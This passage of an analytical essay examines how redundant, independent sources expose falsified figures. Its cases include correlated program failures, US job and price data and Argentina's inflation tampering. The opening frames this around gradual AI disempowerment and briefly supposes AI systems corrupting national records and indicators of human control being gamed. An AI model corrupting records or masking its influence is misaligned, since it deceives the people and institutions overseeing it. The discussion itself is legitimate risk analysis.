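Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and government can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because influence between them can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the government shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The economy, culture and government also face the same pressure to replace people with something cheaper or faster. Failure under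 this shared pressure would be a common-cause failure among the institutions that should act on information, rather than among the sources that provide it.

Proposed new indicators of human influence include AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These indicators could give a warning that crime and income figures would not, but they would be easy to game. For example, if a manager approves whatever an AI system decides, the company can report that people make all its decisions.

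The process may start before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. The teams' work could displace purely human work if it is cheaper or better in other ways, even if it reflects human values less well. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the presence of a person does not guarantee independent human judgement.

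*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently having no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't meet this definition by itself, so a country that lets AI systems run its tax office isn't permanently disempowered if it could still replace them.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, accepts one of the paper's main points, that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive but won't have to once AI makes their labour obsolete. Critics find it harder to see how people would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted, since an honest AI adviser would warn its owner, who could tell it to change course.

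Defenders of the theory point to the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has very little say in how it does so or how the government spends the money. Critics reply that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I defied Parliament, fought a civil war and was executed. The monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is a poor example of rulers losing power without resistance.

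*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios generally underestimate opposition, and that they include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would limit them. People interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands that included protection from AI. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that begins because people expect advanced AI and is powerful enough to change how AI develops. Such an upheaval could happen before the technology arrives, or even prevent its arrival.

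Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect AI-powered security forces to suppress protest and competition to weaken any rules that limit AI. Jedlička also makes large concessions. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he thinks events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He does not claim to be able to predict which path a society will take.

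His argument is strongest where people feel the harm themselves. Workers who lose their jobs don't need statistics to know it. The people in Christiano's story have much less to protest about, because their lives are comfortable and their sensors show no trouble. Public alarm can also be wrong. As Jedlička points out, a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to.

The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, and Jedlička thinks they will adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. In either scenario, if AI systems corrupted one country's records, its trading partners' records might survive to contradict them. This protection would be weaker if the partners all used AI systems from the same few companies, and Jedlička notes that the systems that now dominate the market come largely from the United States.

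## How much protection does each extra source add?

A country with twenty trading partners has twenty foreign customs offices whose records could contradict a false export figure. Suppose each office has a 50% chance of missing the falsehood, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty miss it is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. In general, if each of k independent sources misses a falsehood with probability q, they all miss it with probability q^k, so even mediocre sources are very likely to catch it if there are enough of them.

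Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that something blinds all the offices at once, such as a flaw in customs software that they all bought from one company. If c is the probability of such a common-cause failure, the chance that every source misses the falsehood is

c + (1 − c)q^k.

With c = 0.05 and q = 0.5, this comes to about 8 per cent for five offices, 5.1 per cent for ten and 5.0 per cent for twenty. A thousand more offices would not bring it below 5 per cent, but reducing c to 0.025 would halve it. The shared flaw is present only one time in 20, but it raises the total risk for twenty offices from about one in a million to about one in 20, a factor of about 50,000.

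### A hundred sources that count as five

Sources can also share some of their errors without failing together every time. Two polling firms that both struggle to reach young men will often err in the same direction, but not always. Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. If each of n sources has errors with variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the sources' average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent sources it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

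m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 100 sources count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. A thousand such sources count as 4.98, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 5. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3. Someone who already has ten similar sources therefore gains more from finding a few that err for different reasons than from hundreds of the same kind.

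The formula assumes that the errors are about equally large, that the user takes a simple average, and that the errors scatter around the truth. If all 100 sources read two points too low, so does their average. The formula also describes how precisely sources estimate a figure, not how well they expose a lie. Shared error can make a lie easier to detect. If bad weather lowers two honest job counts by similar amounts, the gap between them stays small, so a lie in one is easier to spot. At a correlation of 0.8, the typical gap is less than half what it would be if the errors were unrelated. This advantage disappears if the tamperer can alter both counts, or if one count partly copies the other.

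Deliberate tampering is worse than random error because the tamperer chooses which sources to corrupt. Suppose nineteen private indexes are adjusted every year to match one official index. A random fault in one of the twenty has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting the official index. A tamperer would pick the official index, and the yearly adjustment would spread the error to the other nineteen. Past correlations don't reliably reveal shared weaknesses, because two sources whose random errors have never coincided may still keep their records in the same data centre.

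### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have tested the assumption of independence more directly than statisticians can. To guard against mistakes in critical software, they sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and compare the results, a method called N-version programming. Airbus used two programs to control the flaps of its A310 aircraft, and the Swedish railways switched signals to red if two programs disagreed. The method works best if the versions fail independently of each other.

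*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

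Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults involved students from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart.

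The programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs. Something similar can happen with official statistics. Tax records miss undeclared cash wages because employers hide them, and household surveys may miss the same wages because workers hide them too.

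The experiment started a long dispute. Its main critic was Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a leading advocate of the method. He and his former students blamed the results on casual methods and classroom programmers. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process that isolates the teams and controls their communication to make their work as independent as possible. In a UCLA study of six versions, his group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before accepting the programs.

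Knight and Leveson replied that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which the UCLA study had not tested. They also argued that its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the versions had little chance to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs written by teams using a method close to UCLA's. That study also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics was among its researchers.

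Redundancy still helped a great deal. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on average about 700 times in a million cases, while three versions that voted failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the three together would have failed about once. These were small programs written by students, so the rates can't be applied to customs offices or price indexes, but redundancy can evidently help a lot and still protect far less than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

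It is also hard to prove that any set of sources is independent enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high, because the failures are too rare to observe. A statistics office that publishes twelve inflation figures a year has far less data than engineers with a million test cases. Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but these versions add much less protection if they share errors.

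### Two job counts and one benchmark

Ordinary indicators often depend on one another in ways their users don't notice. The United States has two well-known monthly estimates of employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a government agency, produces one by surveying employers. ADP, a payroll company, produces the other from its records of more than 26 million employees at half a million employers.

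ADP Research weights these records to represent the whole country, using the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. This official BLS count covers more than 95 per cent of workers and appears about five months late. BLS also uses it to correct its own monthly survey once a year. ADP's estimate for September 2025 changed after a new release of the count, even though the release only covered employment up to March. ADP Research explained that it also uses the count to adjust the growth rates of its client sample.

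If someone falsified the BLS survey for one month, ADP's payroll data could contradict it within weeks. But falsifying the quarterly count would eventually move both monthly estimates towards the false total. The two estimates therefore give more protection than one source, but less than two independent ones. The quarterly count would be difficult to falsify, because BLS compiles it mainly from state unemployment insurance records and state agencies help review it.

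These estimates became politically important in August 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, after the July employment report showed unexpectedly slow growth and very large downward revisions. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Trump accused McEntarfer, without evidence, of manipulating the report. Revisions are a normal part of the survey. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that they tend to be small but have grown in recent years. ADP Research says its final estimates for the first half of 2025 are very close to those of BLS. This agreement is some evidence against the accusation, but the two estimates share a benchmark, which makes that evidence weaker.

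On 7 August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as commissioner, together with dozens of other nominees, by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto is a career economist who joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. Neither the dismissal nor the appointment is evidence that anyone falsified figures, before or since. But a president's power to remove the commissioner is a possible common cause, because the commissioner's office produces both the monthly survey and the count that ADP relies on.

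News reports of such events can also be less independent than they look. The radio stations WIKY, KFGO and 93.3 The Drive all published Mutikani's report for the Reuters news agency on their websites, so their agreement reflects only one reporter's work. Similarly, *Private inflation data shows some prices rising due to inflation* (2025), in the trade publication Treasury & Risk, used the same wording as Bloomberg's *Absent CPI, Private US Inflation Data Show Tariff ‘Turbulence’* (2025), which had appeared a day earlier. Sharing copy lets small outlets cover events that they couldn't afford to report themselves, but any error in the original then appears in every outlet that publishes it.

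### A month without a price index

Private price indexes are more independent, at least in the prices they collect. State Street's PriceStats gathers more than 500,000 online prices a day, while BLS collects about 80,000 a month for the official consumer price index (CPI). PriceStats could therefore contradict falsified official prices, as private indexes did in Argentina. But where possible it uses the official weights, which are the shares of household spending that go on categories such as food or furniture. If someone falsified those weights to give too much importance to goods that were getting cheaper, PriceStats could repeat the error. Truflation, which publishes a rival index, says it takes its weights from several independent sources.

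A government shutdown tested how well such indexes can replace an official one. From 1 October to 12 November 2025, BLS suspended most of its price collection, and it never published an overall CPI for October. The monthly series had run without a break since January 1921 (O'Trakoun, 2025, *Phantom Figures*). Because everyone knew the October figure was missing, the shutdown didn't test whether private sources would expose a false one.

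Alternative indicators gave a reasonable picture of goods prices. PriceStats rose 0.16 per cent in October, after 0.24 per cent in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Dangerous Economist's *Alternative Measure of October Inflation Finds It ‘Remains Firm but Not Frightening’* (2025). The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's weekly retail index, which combines public and private data, suggested that annual goods inflation had increased.

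Services were harder to estimate because O'Trakoun had few current prices. He used ADP's pay data as a rough guide, since wages are the largest cost for many service businesses. He found no good substitute for the official household survey of unemployment, which had also stopped. Unemployment insurance claims were available, but they leave out many first-time job seekers and people whose benefits have run out. GlobeSt's *Private inflation estimates fill void as government data stalls* (2025) reported that economists in a FactSet survey expected prices to have risen 0.2 per cent in October, but their forecasts added no new price data.

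Some private and public forecasts also needed the missing figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes a "nowcast", an estimate of current inflation before the official data arrive. Its model uses official monthly inflation rates, so the bank had to generate an October rate itself before it could estimate later months, according to its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025).

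The gap affected official figures for months. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the agency carried September's prices forward to October for the goods and services in its survey. For rents it used April's figures, because it visits each group of homes only every six months. This froze the rent index for October. BLS later compared the published figures with those produced by several other ways of filling the gap. In March 2026, the published annual increase in rents was 2.56 per cent, while the alternatives gave between 2.81 and 3.11 per cent. The difference almost disappeared in April, when BLS visited the same group of homes again.

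BLS had publicly explained the method and said when its effects would end. It kept to its existing rules partly because a last-minute change could have looked like manipulation. If someone had quietly introduced an error of the same size, PriceStats would probably not have caught it, because online shop prices contain little information about rents. The correction came from BLS's next visit to the same homes, so it depended on the office that had published the low figure.

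The November CPI was also unusually low. At the time, economists suspected that late collection had caught too many holiday discounts. The New York Fed's *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (2026) found that December's figures reversed the apparent slowdown, with underlying inflation at 2.83 per cent, up from 2.55 per cent in September. The Federal Reserve had held its last meeting of 2025 before the November CPI came out on 18 December, as Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) noted.

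Financial contracts still needed a number for October. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with the CPI, and its rules include a method for replacing a missing figure. NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* describes the calculation, which converts the annual rate of inflation to September into a monthly rate with a twelfth root and applies that rate to September's index. The result was an increase of about 0.25 per cent. In *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, the US Treasury set the October index at 325.604 and said it would keep that number even if BLS later reported the real one.

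Inflation swaps, private contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to inflation, had the same problem. Mondo Visione reported that ISDA, the trade association for such contracts, recommended using the Treasury's method so that firms would not each choose their own. The substitute therefore contained no October prices, even though PriceStats had been collecting hundreds of thousands of them every day. The practical harm was small because no bond about to mature depended on the October number. But no private index, however accurate, could have changed what bondholders received, because the rules for their bonds did not refer to one.

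## What happened when Argentina falsified its inflation figures?

Argentina's government published an inflation rate every month for almost nine years, and by most independent estimates it was far too low. The series had no obvious gap, unlike the American price index, which was missing for October 2025. The government controlled the statistics office, could fine its critics, and owed money on bonds whose payments depended on the index. The case is therefore a hard test of whether many sources and observers can defeat a powerful tamperer.

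### The takeover of the statistics office

Inflation reached 12.3 per cent in 2005, and the government spent the next year trying to hold it down with price controls and boycotts of shops. It also put pressure on the staff of INDEC, the national statistics institute, according to a chronology in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016). The government wanted INDEC to tell it which shops the price collectors visited, to give less weight to goods whose prices rose fastest, and to record the official controlled price of a product even in shops that didn't have it.

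Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the team that compiled the CPI, says she refused to manipulate the data. The government suspended her in January 2007, dismissed her in February, and replaced her with Beatriz Paglieri, an assistant to the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno. The official monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1 per cent in January to 0.4 per cent in February. INDEC stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the total and announced changes in method that it never explained.

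INDEC employees soon told the public what had happened and began monthly protests. Opposition senators asked a federal prosecutor to intervene in February, and by May a prosecutor spoke of serious irregularities. The detection lag, the time from the start of tampering until someone outside recognises it, was a few weeks at most. Grimes's model of slow leaks doesn't fit this case well, because the government had to push out the people who knew how to compile the index honestly, and they had good reason to talk.

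Rival estimates soon multiplied. Bevacqua started an index using INDEC's old method, and several provincial statistical agencies collected their own prices. Many private consultancies had long estimated inflation, but a consultancy director told GlobalCapital for *ARGENTINA*, its 2011 report on the dispute, that before 2007 nobody paid for their estimates because everyone trusted the official one. Some of the indicators that exposed the tampering, including Bevacqua's index, didn't exist when it began.

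The unofficial rates averaged about ten percentage points above the official one. In early 2011 the official rate was 10 per cent, while most private estimates were between 20 and 30 per cent. These estimates were not fully independent of each other. Bevacqua's series for 2007 borrowed from the index of Mendoza province and from a private firm, and another well-known series was an average of private estimates. But the most detailed evidence came from software, which had little in common with the provincial price collectors.

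### Prices from supermarket websites

The economist Alberto Cavallo built that software with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Every day from October 2007 to March 2011 it read the price of every product on the websites of supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, about 20,000 products per shop. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, describes how he turned these prices into an index:

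1. Divide each product's price by its price the day before.
2. Take the geometric mean of these ratios within each category, such as milk. If one of two milks rises 2 per cent and the other doesn't change, the category rises about 1 per cent.
3. Multiply the daily results together to get an index for each category.
4. Average the categories, using the weights from the official CPI.

He compared the result with the official figures for the same categories, mainly food, drink and household goods. He used the largest supermarket in four countries but had to use a smaller one in Venezuela. He could not match the Venezuelan store's products to the official categories, so he took an unweighted average of all the price changes.

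The two measures matched closely in Chile, where annual inflation averaged 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent in the official figures. They also showed similar general levels of inflation in Colombia, Brazil and Venezuela, though in Brazil and Venezuela the rises and falls came at different times. In Argentina, online inflation averaged 20.14 per cent a year and official inflation 8.38 per cent. Cavallo describes the online rate as nearly three times the official one, although these averages give a ratio of 2.4. Over the whole period, online prices more than doubled while the official index rose 35 per cent.

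The results from the other four countries count against two possible defences of INDEC, that supermarkets raise prices faster online than in their shops and that the software was faulty. Either problem should have appeared in those countries too. High inflation alone can't explain the gap either, because Venezuela's inflation was even higher than Argentina's and its online and official figures were close, at 27.43 per cent and 29.38 per cent. Argentina should have been one of the easier countries to match, since the supermarket was the country's largest and INDEC also collected its prices in Buenos Aires.

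The comparison assumes that the other four governments were honest. It is also too rough to detect small falsifications. The Venezuelan figures differed by about two percentage points a year, so tampering of that size could have been mistaken for ordinary error.

Cavallo tested other innocent explanations. A second Argentine supermarket, which sold only online and to richer customers, also showed much higher inflation than the official figures. So did the 597 products whose prices the government controlled at some point, because shops raised them quickly once the controls ended. Cavallo could also copy the official list of goods for the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. The basket's price rose 91 per cent online and 31 per cent in the official series. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the basket's online price jumped, but its official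 price hardly moved.

Official inflation rose and fell at about the same times as online inflation, and Cavallo could reproduce the official series fairly well by taking a third of the online rate. He suspects that a handful of people changed the total at the end of the process, which would have been easier than altering thousands of prices. The pattern fits this explanation but can't prove it. Prosecutors later accused Paglieri of also changing methods and records.

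The Argentine government couldn't easily stop this work. Fieldworkers have to enter shops, where officials can follow them or pressure the manager, but Cavallo's software could read the websites from another country. A supermarket could have posted false prices online, but then it would have had to sell at those prices or turn customers away. Blocking the software might have worked for a time, though any shopper could still have copied the prices by hand.

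### Official figures that contradicted one another

INDEC also published figures that didn't fit its own consumer price index (CPI). One was the GDP deflator, the price measure used to calculate real growth. The deflator moved closely with the CPI from 1994 to 2006, but rose much faster from 2007. By late 2012, the CPI showed inflation of about 10 per cent and the deflator about 20 per cent, while average wages were rising about 30 per cent a year.

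The government probably let the deflator rise faster than the CPI because using the false inflation rate for both would have implied implausibly high real growth, which Cavallo and colleagues put at 15 per cent or more. Few voters follow the deflator, so letting it rise did the government little political harm. The official growth rates were probably still too high. When Cavallo used online prices instead of the official deflator, growth in the year to March 2011 came to only 0.5 per cent. This estimate is rough because supermarket prices are a poor guide to the cost of machinery or government services.

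In 2009 the president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, asked five public universities to review INDEC's work. They finished in July 2010, but the government had not published their report more than eight months later. GlobalCapital reported that four of the universities withheld their findings because they feared for their funding. The University of Buenos Aires put its report online. It found that between March 2007 and April 2010 INDEC's wage index had risen 80 per cent and its CPI only 28 per cent, with no sign that workers had become productive enough to explain the gap. It also found that INDEC's CPI had tracked three provinces' price indexes much less closely since the end of 2006.

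Other parts of the state acted as if the official rate were wrong. In February 2011 the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30 per cent. According to Bevacqua, the labour ministry used her index. The main union federation, a government ally, surveyed supermarket prices itself and negotiated raises of 20 to 30 per cent.

### What households believed

Ordinary people weren't fooled for long either. Torcuato Di Tella University had begun asking households in August 2006 how much inflation they expected over the next year, so the survey covers the periods before and after the takeover, which Cavallo and colleagues treat as a natural experiment. The median answer soon moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones, which newspapers were already reporting in 2007. But the survey can't show whether people ignored INDEC's figures or adjusted for their bias.

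To find out, the researchers ran an experiment in December 2012 with 3,138 people in an online opinion poll. Some received no information. The others read one sentence that put annual inflation at about 10, 20 or 30 per cent and attributed the figure to either an official or an unofficial indicator. All six messages were literally true, because INDEC's CPI, deflator and wage index gave three different rates, and the researchers found three unofficial estimates to match.

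The researchers expected people to combine the evidence like this:

new belief = (1 − v − w) × old belief + v × unofficial rate + w × (official rate − expected bias)

The weights v and w depend on how precise people think each source is. Someone who thinks INDEC understates inflation by ten points expects a bias of −10, so they treat an official rate of 10 per cent as 20 per cent. Everyone then estimated inflation over the past year. People who had read nothing gave an average of 28.3 per cent.

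| Rate in the message | Average answer if the source was official | Average answer if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 28.6 per cent | 26.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 33.6 per cent | 28.9 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 42.1 per cent | 34.8 per cent |

People used the official figures, since higher ones led to higher estimates. But an official 10 per cent had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20 per cent, and an official 20 per cent almost the same as an unofficial 30 per cent. On average, people were adding back the ten points INDEC had removed. The rate INDEC was actually publishing for consumer prices, about 10 per cent, left their estimates roughly where they would have been without it.

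These people were better informed than most. About 61 per cent had completed college or similar study, compared with 16 per cent of the population, and a far smaller share had voted for Fernández de Kirchner. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the sample to match the country. The size of the effects is less certain, because in their earlier experiments about half of the response came from causes other than learning, such as repeating a number just seen. Stefan Nagel, an economist who commented on the paper, also objected that the messages didn't name the indicator. Most respondents probably assumed that an official 30 per cent was the CPI, when it was wage growth.

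The experiment took place almost six years after the takeover, when people had had plenty of time to learn how large the bias was. Nagel contrasts Argentina with Ecuador, where a software bug distorted the inflation figures for several months. Carrillo and Emran (2012) found that this error substantially affected people's expectations. Ecuadorians had no dismissed statistician or striking staff to warn them. People seem able to correct for a false figure once they know roughly how false it is, but this ability protects them much less against tampering that nobody suspects.

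The tampering may also have made people distrust good news. Raising the unofficial rate in the message from 20 to 30 per cent increased the average answer by 5.9 points, but lowering it from 20 to 10 per cent reduced the answer by only 2.5. The researchers suggest that people suspected any low figure was false, whoever published it. This remains a conjecture because they had no comparable experiment from before 2007. If it is right, the false index also made honest sources less useful.

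In 2013 the government tried to lower actual prices by freezing those of hundreds of products in large supermarkets, choosing goods with a large weight in the CPI. This was gaming rather than tampering, and it lowered an independent indicator. The annual inflation rate from PriceStats, the private company that grew out of Cavallo's project, fell from 25.8 per cent in January to 17.7 per cent in May. PriceStats took most of its prices from the kind of shops where the government was enforcing the freeze.

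Households still expected inflation of about 30 per cent. When the researchers questioned shoppers outside four supermarkets in Buenos Aires, prices had risen 1.9 per cent over the year for price-controlled products and 21.7 per cent for others, but the shoppers remembered no difference between them. They also tended to remember larger price rises than the real ones. Shopping could persuade people that the official figure of 10 per cent was wrong, but they needed the published indexes to know the true rate.

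### Fines for forecasters and losses for bondholders

In February 2011, Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies and gave them 48 hours to explain their methods. He relied on a law against misleading advertising and let INDEC judge the replies. Some firms and Bevacqua received fines of about 500,000 pesos. Juan Luis Bour, chief economist of the research foundation FIEL, predicted that most firms would eventually decide an index wasn't worth the trouble. One consultancy stopped publishing its estimates on 17 March, complaining of "unjust persecution".

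A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened the forecasters with criminal prosecution. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, had begun publishing a monthly average of the private estimates, which kept the figures in the news without exposing any one firm. The monthly average could not protect the provinces, which depended on federal money, and Cavallo reports that seven of them announced they would stop publishing their own price indexes. By then foreign sources mattered more. In February 2012 *The Economist* replaced Argentina's official inflation figures with those of PriceStats.

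Exposing the false figures did little for people who already owned bonds linked to inflation. If the amount owed on a 100-peso bond had followed the official supermarket index from October 2007 to March 2011, the holder would have been due 135 pesos, compared with more than 200 if it had followed the online index. Investors could see the difference, and the price of these bonds quickly fell. But the lower price only meant that holders who sold also took a loss, and the contracts still used INDEC's numbers.

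Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimated in 2011 that the false figures had reduced Argentina's debt by $22 billion and saved it $800 million in interest. One official had told Bevacqua that the purpose was to cheat foreign bondholders. But by 2011 the state pension system held most of the country's debt, so much of the loss fell on Argentines. The government also paid more for new loans, including 15 per cent interest on debt sold to Venezuela in 2008. Bevacqua thinks the main motive was the 2007 presidential election. Cavallo thinks the government wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, and then found it hard to admit the lie.

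### The censure and the end of the false index

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data, but it did not find Argentina in breach until July 2011, more than four years after the takeover (IMF, 2016). It issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina and gave it until 29 September to correct its inflation and growth figures (IMF, 2013). MercoPress' *IMF again warns Argentina new inflation index is not enough* (2013) called the censure an unprecedented step against a member country and said it could lead to Argentina losing its voting rights.

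Argentina missed the deadline. In January 2014 INDEC introduced a new index, which at first matched the private estimates but fell below them again within months. The tampering ended only after voters elected an opposition candidate, Mauricio Macri, as president. In December 2015 the new head of INDEC compared the agency to "scorched earth" and suspended its price indexes. Bevacqua returned as technical director but lost her job again in February 2016. The IMF lifted its censure on 9 November 2016.

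The correction lag, the time from recognizing the false figures to correcting them, was therefore almost nine years if it ended when INDEC withdrew the false index, and longer if it ended with the IMF's approval. People outside the government knew the truth early but had no power to replace the official number.

The courts took even longer, convicting Moreno and Paglieri on 7 August 2024 after a complaint made in February 2007. Judges gave them suspended three-year sentences for abuse of authority and destroying public records, in a case that covered only 2006 and 2007. In July 2026 an appeals court ordered the trial court to reconsider whether the time limit for prosecution had expired, according to Infobae's *Casación ordenó revisar la prescripción de Guillermo Moreno* (2026). The prosecutor has since asked the Supreme Court to overturn that ruling, as Infobae's *Caso INDEC* (2026) reported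 on 25 September.

### Why this falsehood was easy to expose

The tampering was unusually crude. It cut the reported inflation rate by more than half, and it concerned prices that Argentines paid every week. People also had to estimate inflation for themselves, because the law didn't let them link contracts to a price index or write them in dollars. Anyone agreeing a rent or a wage for the coming year stood to lose money by believing INDEC. The dismissed head of the price team knew how to rebuild the old index, and Moreno couldn't fine MIT.

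Other indicators were harder to check independently. Using online food prices, Cavallo estimated that 25.9 per cent of Argentines were poor in early 2011, compared with 9.9 per cent in the official figures. He could correct the cost of living, but he still had to take people's incomes from INDEC's own survey. If the government had falsified that survey as well, he could not have detected it from online prices. In April 2014 the government announced that it would stop publishing the poverty rate.

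## How often, and how soon, are false figures detected?

Argentina's inflation figures, Greece's budget deficits and the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard are famous examples of false figures because somebody exposed them. Nobody can list the undetected cases, so nobody can tell from famous ones what share of false figures is detected. Famous cases can also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose 1,000 companies start falsifying their accounts, and investigators catch 150 within a year, catch another 150 later and never catch the other 700. A researcher who studies the 300 known cases will find that half were caught within a year, although the true figure for all 1,000 companies is 15 per cent.

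Samples of exposed frauds can also leave out frauds that were caught early. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of exposed frauds at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) point out that some frauds end so early that the public never hears of them. A company's board might discover a false entry, stop the person responsible and keep the matter quiet.

To estimate how much fraud escapes detection, a researcher needs a group of companies that came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An accounting scandal in 2001 produced such a group.

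### What closer scrutiny revealed

The scandal at the American energy company Enron also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen and had to find new auditors. The new auditors were afraid of missing another Enron, and journalists and short sellers hoped to find one. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared the misconduct that came to light at Andersen's former clients with that at other companies.

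They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Andersen's collapse was unexpected, so fear of the extra scrutiny can't have deterred anyone beforehand. Let f be the share of companies that commit fraud, and d the normal chance that someone catches a fraud. The inference then takes three steps:

1. Among companies with other auditors, the share that people catch is f × d.
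2. Assume that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The share that people catch there is f × 1.
3. Divide the first share by the second. The unknown f cancels, which leaves d.

One measure was restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published. Leaving out clerical errors, the published results correspond to restatements at 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 per cent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives about 0.34. A narrower measure, securities fraud that auditors helped to expose, gives 0.29, but it rests on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures gives a best estimate that people catch about a third of corporate fraud in normal times (0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45).

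Two broader measures give higher estimates, 0.47 for securities fraud of all kinds and 0.52 for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, took action over a company's accounts. Dyck and colleagues trust these estimates less because the extra scrutiny was unlikely to expose everything the measures cover. For example, a new auditor has little chance of discovering that a client is fixing prices with a competitor.

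The estimate of one third assumes that scrutiny exposed all the fraud at former Andersen clients. That is almost certainly too strong an assumption, even for accounting fraud, so a third is an upper bound on the normal chance of detection. If scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the fraud, the normal chance would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 26 per cent.

The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups is easier to doubt, since an auditor that missed Enron's fraud might have tolerated fraud elsewhere. The researchers checked eight indicators of misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant excess among Andersen's clients. Restatements were somewhat more common among them, at 16.4 per cent compared with 13.7, though chance could explain the difference. If the difference was real, correcting for it would raise the estimate based on restatements from 0.34 to about 0.40. From 2004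 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, the former Andersen clients no longer stood out, which suggests that they were not unusually dishonest.

The researchers estimate that 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41 per cent misreport their accounts in ways beyond clerical error. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud. Companies almost always settle such cases before a verdict, so intent is rarely proved, and a restatement may follow an honest mistake.

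These rates don't carry over directly to national statistics, because outsiders can collect shop prices themselves but can't recount a company's invoices. The change in 2001 is more widely relevant. The evidence against these companies was already in their files, and about three times as much misconduct came out when new people had a strong reason to read them. Of the four conditions for protection, the one that had been failing was notice rather than conflict, so more records would have done little good.

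### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

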